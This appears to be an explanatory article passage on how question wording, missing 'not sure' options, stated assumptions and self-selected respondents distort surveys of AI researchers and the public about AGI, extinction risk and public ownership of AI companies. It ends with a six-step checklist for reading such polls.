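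If the AAAI survey gave researchers no way to say they were unsure, its majority for public ownership would be more reliable than its majority against a halt. In University College London's survey of AI researchers, 25% neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable. Under the deliberately harsh assumption that a quarter of AAAI's respondents also had no opinion and all of them ended up on the majority side, removing them would leave support for public ownership at 57%, still a majority, but opposition to a halt at only 45%.

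AAAI could also have reversed the halt question, for example by asking whether AGI research should continue even if nobody has a way to fully control the systems. Someone who rejects a halt ought to say yes, but many researchers might hesitate. If close to 70% said yes, AAAI's result would look solid, but if 45% did, much of the opposition to a halt would have come from the wording.

A longer dispute concerns AI Impacts, a research organisation whose 2023 survey asked 2,778 researchers about human extinction. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to Scientific American, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

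Dietterich objected in particular to questions that asked respondents to assume someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. A researcher might see a 10% chance of disaster if such a machine exists, but only a 50% chance that anyone will build it. That researcher's overall estimate for this kind of disaster is 5%, so quoting the 10% without the assumption would double it. The answers are still useful for planning, as long as anyone reporting them states the assumption.

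Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey because it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. His complaint about precision is fair, but a question that named one mechanism would leave out all the others, and separate answers for each would be hard to add up. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

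The wording affected the survey's results. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. Answers about timing varied far more. Researchers on average expected an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when they were asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The 69-year gap is a good reason not to rely on either date, whereas the extinction answers were at least roughly similar across versions.

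Even a perfectly neutral question would not have corrected for who chose to answer. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% took part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracted more junior people and people keen to make their views known.

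Polls of the public on extinction from AI vary even more with the time limit. In 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction at some point. When Rethink Priorities set time limits, 22% thought this at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten. Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, and 4% chose AI while 42% chose nuclear war. The answer options differed between questions, but a person could consistently think that AI is likely to cause extinction eventually, unlikely to do so soon, and less likely to do so than nuclear war.

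Rethink Priorities also tested whether people were hiding their views to avoid seeming foolish. It asked them to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves, though the median was 13%. Some people may have been understating their own fears or overestimating everyone else's.

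### How to read a poll on AI ownership

These checks take a few minutes and catch most of the problems:

1. Find the question and compare it with the headline. TNW described 69% of Americans as backing "forcing" AI companies to hand over stock, but Verasight's question used the milder word "require".
2. See who would own the shares and what they could do with them. Support for a fund that pays dividends is not support for a government that chooses which models to build.
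3. Look for a reason to say no. If the question gives a benefit but no cost, treat the result as support for the goal until another poll mentions the cost.
4. Turn the statement round. If many people would probably agree with the opposite statement too, the result is weak.
5. Check for a "not sure" option. If there wasn't one, take a third of all respondents away from the larger side. An 89% result still has a majority after that, but a 69% result does not.
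6. Before comparing two polls, list everything that differs between them, including the sample, the date and the earlier questions. Only an experiment that changes the wording and nothing else can show how much the wording mattered.
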